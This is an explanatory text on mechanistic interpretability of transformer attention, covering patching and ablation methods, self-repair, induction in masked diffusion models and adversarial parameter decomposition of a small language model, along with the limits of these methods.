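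Patching can show whether a change in a head's attention comes from the query or the key. Suppose one prompt ends with "John gave a drink to", which should be completed with "Mary", and a second prompt swaps the names in that clause. A researcher can save the residual-stream vector at the final "to" in the second prompt, then run the first prompt with that vector as the input to W_Q in one name mover head, leaving the inputs to W_K and W_V unchanged. If the head's attention moves from "Mary" to "John", the change comes from the query. Patching the whole residual stream would also change later heads and MLP layers, making the result harder to interpret. The "Aunt Sally" and banana interventions were more specific because they changed single features on one side of the QK circuit.

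Researchers can also test an explanation by deleting everything it does not cover. McDougall and colleagues kept L10H7's output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, which preserved 95.2 per cent of the head's effect. Limiting the head's output to copy suppression preserved 81.1 per cent. They left the attention to the tokens they kept unchanged, so the 95.2 per cent result shows which tokens matter to the head's effect, but not that its attention to them could have been calculated.

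Because removing almost any part of a network can do some harm, an ablation needs a comparison. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, and compared four first-layer heads with four others from the same layer:

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| The most important of the four alone | 60% |
| All four | 15% |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 85% |

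Removing any one of the other three heads lowered accuracy by only 1 to 7 points, so someone testing heads one at a time could easily have dismissed them.

### Compensation and unnatural activations

Later layers can also change what they do after an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have explained the effect.

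In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how much the rest of a model compensates on ordinary text when a single head is removed. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head directly adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for 0.3. The models compensated for many heads in later layers, but usually only in part, and the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

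Some of this compensation comes from the final normalisation. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, and the head contributes 0.5 of it. Without the head, the residual stream often has a smaller norm, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number. If that number is 2 per cent smaller, the logit becomes 9.5 / 0.98, or about 9.7, so it falls by 0.3 instead of 0.5 even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they consider the figure rough.

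Compensation can also happen through the QK circuits of later heads. In the indirect object task, negative heads such as L10H7 attend to a name more when name movers have predicted it, and backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore makes the negative heads suppress the name less and the backup heads copy it more. McDougall and colleagues found these opposite responses in the weights by combining the name movers' OV matrices with the later heads' QK matrices. The two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation.

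To find out what triggers the backup heads, McDougall and colleagues patched the effects of the ablation into those heads' queries alone. Leaving out the direction that represents the predicted name made little difference to most of the heads, so they must respond mainly to something else in the name movers' output, which the researchers did not identify.

Rushing and Nanda argue that compensation makes it unclear what a head's "true effect" is. They worry less about searches for the heads involved in a task, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial compensation. Borderline heads are easier to misjudge.

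Ablation may also create combinations of activations that no text could produce, and the model's response to them may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Replacing a head's output with zeros is especially risky because it can change the length of the residual stream a lot. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zeros, holding the normalisation divisors fixed, or patching only particular connections. Xu's ablations use zeros, but they also use zeros for the other heads in the comparison, so the large difference is less likely to be an artefact.

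### Induction when the current token is hidden

Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, combined observation, intervention and weight analysis to study masked diffusion language models. These models fill in hidden tokens and can attend to text on both sides. In an ordinary model, an induction head looks for earlier copies of the current token. In a masked diffusion model, a mask replaces that token, and every mask has the same embedding.

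Catruna and Radoi trained small attention-only models and tested them on 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 again, with some tokens masked in one copy. They measured how much the repetition raised the log probability of the correct token. In the six two- and three-layer models they analysed, the gain was 3.5 to 4.9 nats, which makes the correct token roughly 35 to 130 times as likely. They then worked out the mechanism in three steps:

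1. They recorded where each head attended from a masked position. Some first-layer heads attended to the token on its left and others to the token on its right. Four or five second-layer heads gave 25 to 70 per cent of their attention to the answer in the other copy, compared with about 3 per cent for the next head.
2. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its average on sequences without repetition. Removing the main previous-token head lowered the gain by 2.1 to 3.3 nats, and removing the main next-token head lowered it by 1.6 to 3.3.
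3. They split the second-layer heads' attention scores for the answer into contributions from pairs of earlier components. The largest contribution came from the same first-layer head on both the query side and the key side. It added 2.7 to 8.3 to the score, and every other pair added less than 2.4.

The second-layer heads therefore find the answer by matching the mask's neighbours with the answer's neighbours. The ablations alone could not have shown this, because removing a first-layer head changes the queries, keys and values of all later heads at once.

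In a further test, one earlier passage matched only the token to the left of the mask, another matched only the token to the right, and the two supported different answers. The models gave these answers nearly equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the answer supported by the right-hand token, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards the other answer.

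Varying the input also showed that heads other than these two contribute to the mechanism. The gain was 2.3 nats when only one neighbour on each side matched and 4.3 nats when two on each side did. Weaker heads that attend two positions away provide the extra information, but removing one of them lost only 0.4 to 0.7 nats.

To split the scores exactly, Catruna and Radoi replaced the normalisation divisors with constants and briefly retrained the models, which lowered the two-layer models' average gain from 4.1 to 3.7 nats. They also caution that tests on random tokens cannot show whether the same mechanism supports learning from context in natural language.

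### A head that seems to close brackets

In another case from 2026, attention patterns contradicted a guess based on the weights of a character-level transformer with 24 heads, trained on texts by Nietzsche. One head stood out as a copying head, with a score of 0.615 out of 1 based on the eigenvalues of its OV table. The next highest score was 0.35. The table also showed that attending to "(" would raise the logit of ")" by 0.556, while attending to ")" would lower the logit of "(". From these weights, the head looks like one that closes brackets.

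To close brackets reliably, the head would have to attend to an opening bracket that was still unclosed. On test prompts, it attended most to the most recent opening bracket, whether or not that bracket had been closed. In "A (B (C) D", only the first opening bracket is unclosed, but the head attended more to the second. A similar guess about quotation marks was also wrong. The head's largest copying entry was for the quotation mark, but its attention followed the induction pattern.

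The evidence comes from a few hand-written prompts and includes no ablation, so it doesn't show whether the bracket entries in the OV table help the model. They may be half of a mechanism whose QK half the model never learned. But attending to the latest bracket is enough to close a single pair correctly, so the head may help in those simpler cases.

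## Both analyses applied to one small language model

A guess from the weights is hard to check against an attention pattern when the two are in different units. For the bracket head, the guess was a table of tokens and the pattern was a set of attention shares. Bushnaq and colleagues define a data-independent measure and a data-dependent measure on the same pieces of W_Q and W_K, and use both to explain three attention behaviours in a small language model.

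The model has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. It has four layers with six heads each, a head dimension of 128 and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, and it uses rotary position embeddings. The researchers trained it on part of the Pile, a public collection of text that includes web pages, scientific papers and code. Their analysis of attention mostly concerns layer 1, the second layer when counting from zero.

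### Training the subcomponents

The subcomponents of adversarial parameter decomposition need not be perpendicular, unlike singular directions. The method trains them so that the model needs only a few of them on any one token. Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix u v^T, where the read vector v is a direction in the residual stream. When the residual stream has a component along v, the subcomponent adds a multiple of the write vector u to the query or key.

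The training has five requirements:

1. The subcomponents of a matrix must add up to that matrix, apart from a remainder that training keeps small.
2. A second network reads the model's activations and assigns every subcomponent an importance g, between 0 and 1, at every token.
3. The procedure multiplies each subcomponent by m = g + (1 − g) r, where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 therefore stays intact, while the procedure may keep, weaken or remove one with importance 0.
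4. With these altered weights, the model must still make nearly the same predictions. This has to hold for random values of r, and also when an adversarial search picks the values that do the most damage.
5. Two penalties keep the importances low and discourage subcomponents that matter on a large share of tokens.

The adversarial search prevents subcomponents from being labeled unimportant just because their effects cancel. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a method that only tests removing them together could label both unimportant. The search would remove just one, which would change the logit by 5.

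Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 weight matrices in the four layers. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents ended up in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. In layer 1, only 15 query and 48 key subcomponents remained in use.

The decomposed model has a loss of 2.72 with every subcomponent present, close to the original model's 2.71. With only the important subcomponents, the loss rises to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold for importance. The original model had reached losses in that range after 8 to 12 per cent of its training.

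Besides importance, the researchers measure a subcomponent's activation, which is v · x times the length of u. A subcomponent can have a large activation on a token and still be unimportant there, because the output would be the same without it. This difference matters for the third behaviour.

### Two measures from one formula

W_Q stacks the query weights of all six heads, and W_K does the same for the keys. A subcomponent therefore has one read vector for the whole layer, but its write vector has a separate part for each head. Let c stand for a query subcomponent, d for a key subcomponent, and u_c^h for the part of the write vector that belongs to head h. Leaving out the small remainders,

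W_Q^h = sum over c of u_c^h v_c^T

W_K^h = sum over d of u_d^h v_d^T

Substituting both into the score at offset τ gives

score = sum over c and d of (x_q · v_c) × (u_c^h · R_τ u_d^h) × (v_d · x_k)

where x_q and x_k are the residual-stream vectors after normalisation and R_τ is the rotation for that offset. Each term is the data-dependent interaction strength of one pair of subcomponents. The terms add up to the score only if one includes the unused subcomponents and the remainders, but the 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use form just 720 pairs per head. That is a much shorter list than the 589,824 entries of the head's QK matrix.

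The middle factor, u_c^h · R_τ u_d^h, requires no input, so it is the natural starting point for a static measure. On its own it would be misleading, because the same subcomponent can be written in different ways. Doubling u_c and halving v_c leaves the subcomponent unchanged but doubles the middle factor. Bushnaq and colleagues correct for this by multiplying by the lengths of both read vectors. Reversing the signs of u_c and v_c also leaves the subcomponent unchanged, but it reverses the middle factor. They correct for that with their slight "cheat", the signs taken from data: s_c is the sign of the average projection x · v_c over tokens where the subcomponent matters, and s_d is its counterpart for the key. The static interaction strength is then

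s_c |v_c| × (u_c^h · R_τ u_d^h) × s_d |v_d|

| Factor | Static measure | Data-dependent measure |
|---|---|---|
| Query side | length of v_c, with its usual sign | x_q · v_c |
| Middle | u_c^h · R_τ u_d^h, for every offset | the same, for the actual offset |
| Key side | length of v_d, with its usual sign | v_d · x_k |

The static value is what the pair would add to the score if both residual-stream vectors had length 1 and lay exactly along the read vectors, in the usual direction. On a real input, the pair's contribution depends on the actual residual-stream vectors.

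For example, let v_c have length 2 and v_d length 1, and let the middle factor be −1.5 at some offset. Suppose that the query's projection is usually positive and the key's usually negative. The static value is 2 × (−1.5) × (−1) = 3. On three different inputs, the pair could add the following to the score:

| Input | x_q · v_c | v_d · x_k | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical match | 4 | −2 | 12 |
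| Key token unrelated to v_d | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Key projection with the unusual sign | 4 | 1 | −6 |

The last case may not be rare. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw indications that a single subcomponent had two unrelated functions, one when its projection was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. An average sign can describe at most one of them. The penalty on frequently important subcomponents is meant to separate such functions into different subcomponents.

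To compare heads, the researchers also standardise each head's static values by subtracting the mean over all pairs and offsets and dividing by the standard deviation. They argue that differences in average and scale are irrelevant because every head has its own softmax, but scale does matter because it affects how sharp a head's attention is. Subtracting the mean can also make a weak positive interaction look negative. The standardised values are useful for comparing how an interaction changes with offset across heads, but they do not measure how much attention the interaction produces.

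### Attention to recent tokens

Six subcomponents of layer 1 feature in the three behaviours. In their names, q stands for query and k for key.

| Subcomponent | Where it matters |
|---|---|
| q:316 | 96.7% of tokens |
| k:329 | 99.8% of tokens |
| k:119 | 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets, line breaks and common words such as "the" |
| q:308 | some uses of "is", "was", "seems" and similar verbs |
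| k:218 | "it" |
| k:485 | "there", "here" and "it", when such a verb follows |

The first behaviour, attention to the previous token, is visible in the attention patterns. The model's clearest "previous token head", L1H1 (head 1 of layer 1), gives that token about 60 per cent of its attention on average, and several other heads in the layer also attend to it a good deal. The weights suggest that the query subcomponent q:316 and the key subcomponent k:329 cause this behaviour. They have the largest weights among the layer's query and key subcomponents, and they matter on nearly every token. Their static interaction is strong at small offsets and weak or negative at larger ones, in L1H1 and in other heads.

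Rotation lets a pair this general direct attention. If the query and key projections were the same at every token, then without rotation the pair would add the same amount to every key's score, which cancels in the softmax. With rotation, the middle factor changes with the offset, so the pair can favour recent tokens whatever they are. The pair's generality also explains why static analysis does well here, since the less the projections vary between texts, the less an input adds to what the weights and the offset already determine.

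Removing the query subcomponent q:316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect. But removing q:316 also removes its interactions with every other key subcomponent, so this test does not isolate its interaction with k:329.

The data-dependent measure isolates the effect of pairing q:316 with k:329 on attention in a given prompt. Subtracting only that pair's contribution from the scores and applying the softmax again gives the attention without the pair. In the prompts the researchers examined, this removed attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been moderate or strong. The calculation does not follow the change through to the model's predictions.

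#### One computation or several

Every query and key subcomponent in layer 1 spans more than one head. This alone is weak evidence that the heads share a computation, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. The method allows each write vector to cover all six heads, so even a random vector would have some weight in each. The offset curves and the ablation are better evidence, because they show that a single read direction supports attention to recent tokens in several heads.

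It is less clear whether this counts as one computation. Suppose each head had its own mechanism for attending to recent tokens, and all of these mechanisms read the same direction. Their matrices would add up to a single rank-one subcomponent. If the model always needed all of them, nothing in the training would favor splitting them. A reply in the comments on the LessWrong post by Bushnaq and colleagues concedes more generally that the method would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every position of every prompt. The subcomponents q:316 and k:329 come close to that case.

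Several heads might attend to the same token to copy different information from it, since each can read at most 128 of the 768 dimensions. The researchers compared the subspaces that the heads' OV matrices read from, giving more weight to directions in which activations vary. These subspaces overlapped about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less. The subspaces that the heads write to overlapped about as much as random ones, or slightly more. This fits the idea that the heads carry different information, but the researchers describe the effects as very weak.

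An example from layer 3 shows how such general attention can support a specific prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Part of the information behind this prediction comes from "princess", through an attention step whose query and key subcomponents are active almost everywhere. Only the copied information is specific to female words, so analyzing the QK side alone would reveal nothing about gender. Removing the output subcomponent that delivers this information changed the model's top prediction to "his".

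### Attention to syntax boundaries

L1H1 gives about 40 per cent of its attention to tokens other than the previous one. The static measure shows that q:316 also interacts with k:119, which might explain some of this. In several heads, including L1H1, this interaction is strongest at larger offsets. The subcomponent q:316 is active nearly everywhere, so whether the pair noticeably raises a score depends on whether an earlier token at a suitable distance activates k:119.

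According to the static curves, the suitable distance differs between heads:

- In L1H4, it is many tokens back.
- In L1H0 and L1H5, it is a few tokens back.
- In L1H2, the effect is mild and limited to very recent tokens.
- In L1H1, the pair seems mainly to increase a boundary token's attention to itself.
- L1H3 is less clear, but it seems to attend to a smaller set of boundary tokens, usually at short range.

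The weights alone are not enough to establish that such attention occurs, because other pairs contribute to the same scores. When the researchers computed the data-dependent contributions on a selection of prompts, the pair accounted for a significant part of the attention that most heads gave to earlier full stops, commas and line breaks. L1H4 seemed able to keep attending to these boundaries at long range, but in the other heads this attention was noticeable only for more recent ones. The researchers suggest that competition from other pairs may be the reason.

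They did not run an ablation for this pair like the one for q:316. Some support comes from a separate analysis of how the model closes brackets. On the text "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The researchers again used an adversarial search to find the subcomponents needed for this one prediction, and were left with 158. In layer 1, the only query subcomponent left at "v" was q:316. The key subcomponents left at "<" were k:329 and k:119, which makes sense because "<" is both recent and a syntax boundary.

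Removing layer 1's attention output subcomponents at "v" reduced the probability of ">" to 0.015. This removes far more than the effect of one pair, but it shows that the prediction depends on layer 1's attention output at that position.

Layer 2's query at "v" depends partly on what layer 1 copied there, and it matches key subcomponents that are active on opening brackets. Removing layer 2's attention output at "v" lowered the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raised that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. The model could still predict a closing bracket, but not which kind. The text contains no bracket that has already been closed, so the example cannot show whether the model avoids the character-level head's mistake.

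### Detecting "it is" and "there is"

In the first two behaviours, the query subcomponent is active almost everywhere. The third depends on specific words on both the query and key sides. Errors in each kind of analysis had to be corrected several times using the other.

The starting point was the query subcomponent q:308. Judging by its activation, it responds to copula verbs such as "is", "was", "seems" and "becomes", which link a subject to a description. However, it is important in only some of the places where it is active. It tends to be important when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here". In "the challenge is enormous", q:308 is strongly active on "is" but unimportant, and the same is usually true after "he", "she" or "they".

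A strongly active query subcomponent can be unimportant because it affects the rest of the model only by changing attention, and in the score formula its contribution includes the projection v_d · x_k on the key side. If no visible token has a large projection onto a key subcomponent that interacts with q:308, the scores hardly change, even if the query's own projection is large. This suggested that q:308 has matching key subcomponents that are active on words like "it" and "there".

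The static measure identified k:218 and k:485. Both interact with q:308 most strongly in L1H3 and less strongly in L1H5, the two heads where q:308 has most of its weight. This behaviour is therefore much more concentrated than the other two.

Looking at text then showed what the two key subcomponents do:

- k:218 is active and important on any "it". Its importance tends to be higher when "it" is a dummy subject, as in "It is unusual", but it also matters in "It is mine", where the word refers to something. The pair therefore detects "it" with a copula verb in general, not just the dummy construction.
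- k:485 is most active on "there" and less so on "here" and "it". Its interaction with q:308 partly duplicates that of k:218, but it contributes less for "it". In one prompt containing "make it probable", the k:218 pair directed attention to "it" and the k:485 pair did not.

(That k:485 matters only when a suitable verb follows does not mean that the model sees ahead. The network that assigns importances reads the whole text, including later tokens.)

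The data-dependent measure also exposed mistakes. A copula verb late in a prompt often interacted strongly with an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The description "detects 'it is'" therefore overstates what the pair detects, which is a copula verb at the current position and an "it" somewhere earlier, with some dependence on the distance. One could have learned from the weights how far back the interaction extends, but recognising a false match requires a text and a knowledge of English, as with "keep ... in bay".

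Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether these false matches occur because layer 1 is too early in the model to work out which words belong together, or because the whole model is too small. They also did not measure whether the matches make the model's predictions worse.

The heads copy similar information for both key subcomponents. When either key subcomponent matters, the same four value subcomponents are the most likely to matter too, while a fifth seems to accompany only k:485. The value subcomponents appear to carry both grammatical information and content. Copying this information may help the model because different kinds of text follow "there is" and "she is", but the researchers did not trace how later layers use it.

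### How far the subcomponents can be trusted

Only the first of the three accounts is supported by a direct ablation of the subcomponent it describes. The other two rely mostly on plots and selected prompts, with no count of how often a pair explains the attention attributed to it. Layer 1 is also the easiest layer of this model to study, because it uses only 848 subcomponents across all its matrices, while the other layers each use between 1,943 and 3,709.

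Goodfire, where the core team works, describes the first two behaviours in its *Paper Summary* as attention algorithms recovered "directly in weight space". The subcomponents are parts of the weights, but the researchers needed about 13 billion tokens from the model's training dataset to find them.

Training the decomposition again would also divide the weights somewhat differently. The researchers ran it with five random seeds and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was only 0.28, compared with about 0.01 before training. The cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read vectors and their write vectors, so 0.28 corresponds to about 0.53 for each vector. The vectors of transcoders, which imitate MLP layers using sparse features, reached 0.81 with the usual training.

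These averages cover the whole model, and large subcomponents that matter everywhere, such as q:316, may be more stable than most. The researchers do not report whether the same three behaviours appeared in every run. They also question whether a network has only one correct decomposition, since many may be equally faithful. The number of subcomponents in use hardly changed when they varied the number available from half to four times the original, which counts in favour of their method. With transcoders, by contrast, a larger dictionary produced correspondingly more features, many of them narrower versions of the same ones.

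Another weakness is that some ways of removing the subcomponents the method labels unimportant ruin the model's predictions. In an adversarial search for such removals, the KL divergence between the original and altered models' predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320 steps.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too much to expect. If 1,000 inactive subcomponents each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to a logit at random, together they typically change it by only about 0.3, but removing all the negative ones would leave a change of about 5. A search can exploit such noise even if the decomposition is otherwise good. The researchers say they do not know how much robustness is enough, but they think a better decomposition could be much more robust.

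For the "princess" prompt, six subcomponents by themselves gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. The six formed a simple explanation, with one path for femaleness and another for the verb "lost". But when an adversarial search could switch the remaining subcomponents on and off, it reduced the probability to below 0.0005. A set of 150 subcomponents withstood the search much better, though not completely. The accounts of the three attention behaviours each name only one or two pairs and were not tested this way, so they may leave out much of what determines attention.

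It is also uncertain whether the method works on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a competing method based on activations, argues that adversarial parameter decomposition has succeeded only on a four-layer toy model, and that its results on larger models are uninterpretable and poor for editing.

 The criticism comes from the proponents of a rival, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

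Bushnaq and colleagues' own evidence on editing is mixed and concerns an MLP layer rather than attention. They changed the write vector of one subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, so that the model would complete them all as surprised faces. The edit worked without any training, but they had picked the task because it looked easy. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects.
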